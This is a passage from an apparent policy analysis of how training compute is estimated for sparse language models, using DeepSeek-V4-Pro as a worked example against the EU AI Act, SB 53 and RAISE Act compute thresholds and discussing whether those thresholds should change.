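The estimate in one of the worked examples also looks far too high. The example assumes 50% utilization for a language model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 H100-hours, and estimates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the 6ND rule, the model would have had to train on 108 trillion tokens, more than any developer has reported for the models discussed here. Utilization was probably much lower, or the hours covered other work. Another example exactly matches Meena's parameters, dataset and 164 passes. Its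 estimate of 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP is about a third higher than Google's figure. This is only just within the 30% margin, because the guidelines calculate the margin as a percentage of the estimate rather than of Google's figure.

### One model on both sides of the line

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, is an example of how much the choice of method can change a compute estimate. Because DeepSeek hasn't published the chip time, the hardware rows below use the 7.9 million H800-hours estimated earlier from DeepSeek-V3's speed.

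| Method | Estimate | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters × tokens | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No |
| The same, plus attention over texts of 4,096 tokens | 1.03 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Chip time at 30% utilization | 8.4 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Chip time at 50% utilization | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 6 × total parameters × tokens | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The last row is wrong, but the others are estimates that a careful analyst might make. Under the Commission's definition, the model is very probably above 10²⁵. The short rule's estimate would cross that threshold if it were only 3% higher, and it leaves out attention over the text, reinforcement learning and the specialist models that DeepSeek trained along the way. Leaving out the input embedding would lower the count slightly. The compute for the specialist models might count only in part, because the guidelines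 exclude the training of teacher models, but the compute for the text they evaluated and for the updates to the final model would count.

The 10²⁶ column is relevant to the United States, where California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 counts both integer and floating-point operations, and it adds the compute for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to that of the original run. As in Europe, operations in low-precision formats count in full. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is so far below the threshold that only the mistake of using total instead of active parameters could put its estimate above it.

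### Thresholds and sparse models

The case for compute thresholds is mainly practical. Developers can estimate training compute before a run starts, outsiders can roughly check it against chip use, and large runs cost so much that a threshold doesn't affect small developers. Erben and colleagues also argue that no other measure available before release does better on these points. These arguments still hold for sparse models. If most leading models are sparse and their advantage over dense models is mainly a constant factor, compute still ranks them in roughly the right order.

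A fixed compute threshold applies equally to sparse and dense models, even though a sparse model may need less compute to reach the same performance. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that it couldn't rule out. The list included Llama 3.1 405B but not DeepSeek-V3, which used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The law of Tian and colleagues suggests a multiplier of 7 to 13 for a run of that size, which means a dense model would need 2.3 to 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match DeepSeek-V3. That multiplier is an extrapolation, but any multiplier above about 3 would put the dense equivalent over the threshold.

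Despite this argument for lowering the threshold, most of the pressure is to raise it. Growth in compute keeps pushing more models over the threshold, and Rahman and colleagues warned in 2024 that thresholds would have to rise to stay focused on the frontier. Erben and colleagues recommend 10²⁶ FLOP, with reviews twice a year, so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have also pushed for a higher threshold. The Commission's capacity is limited too. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began.

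The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold, although tens of models were about to pass it.

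It seems better for laws to keep raw operations as the first filter and handle exceptions separately than to multiply a sparse model's compute by its advantage over dense models. Published multipliers range from 2 to 21 at the same sparsity and budget, so the choice of scaling law would decide which models the rules covered. The AI Act already allows the Commission to designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it, and strong sparse models are obvious candidates.

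Erben and colleagues also want providers to report both a hardware estimate and an operation count, so that regulators can investigate when the two differ. For sparse models, a better check is to divide the operation count by the number of operations the chips could have done at peak speed. For the recent large models with published figures, the result was between 10 and 35% of the 16-bit peak. A result far outside that range would be a reason to ask for the run's logs, whereas a mismatch with a hardware estimate based on an assumed 40% utilization might only mean the model is sparse.
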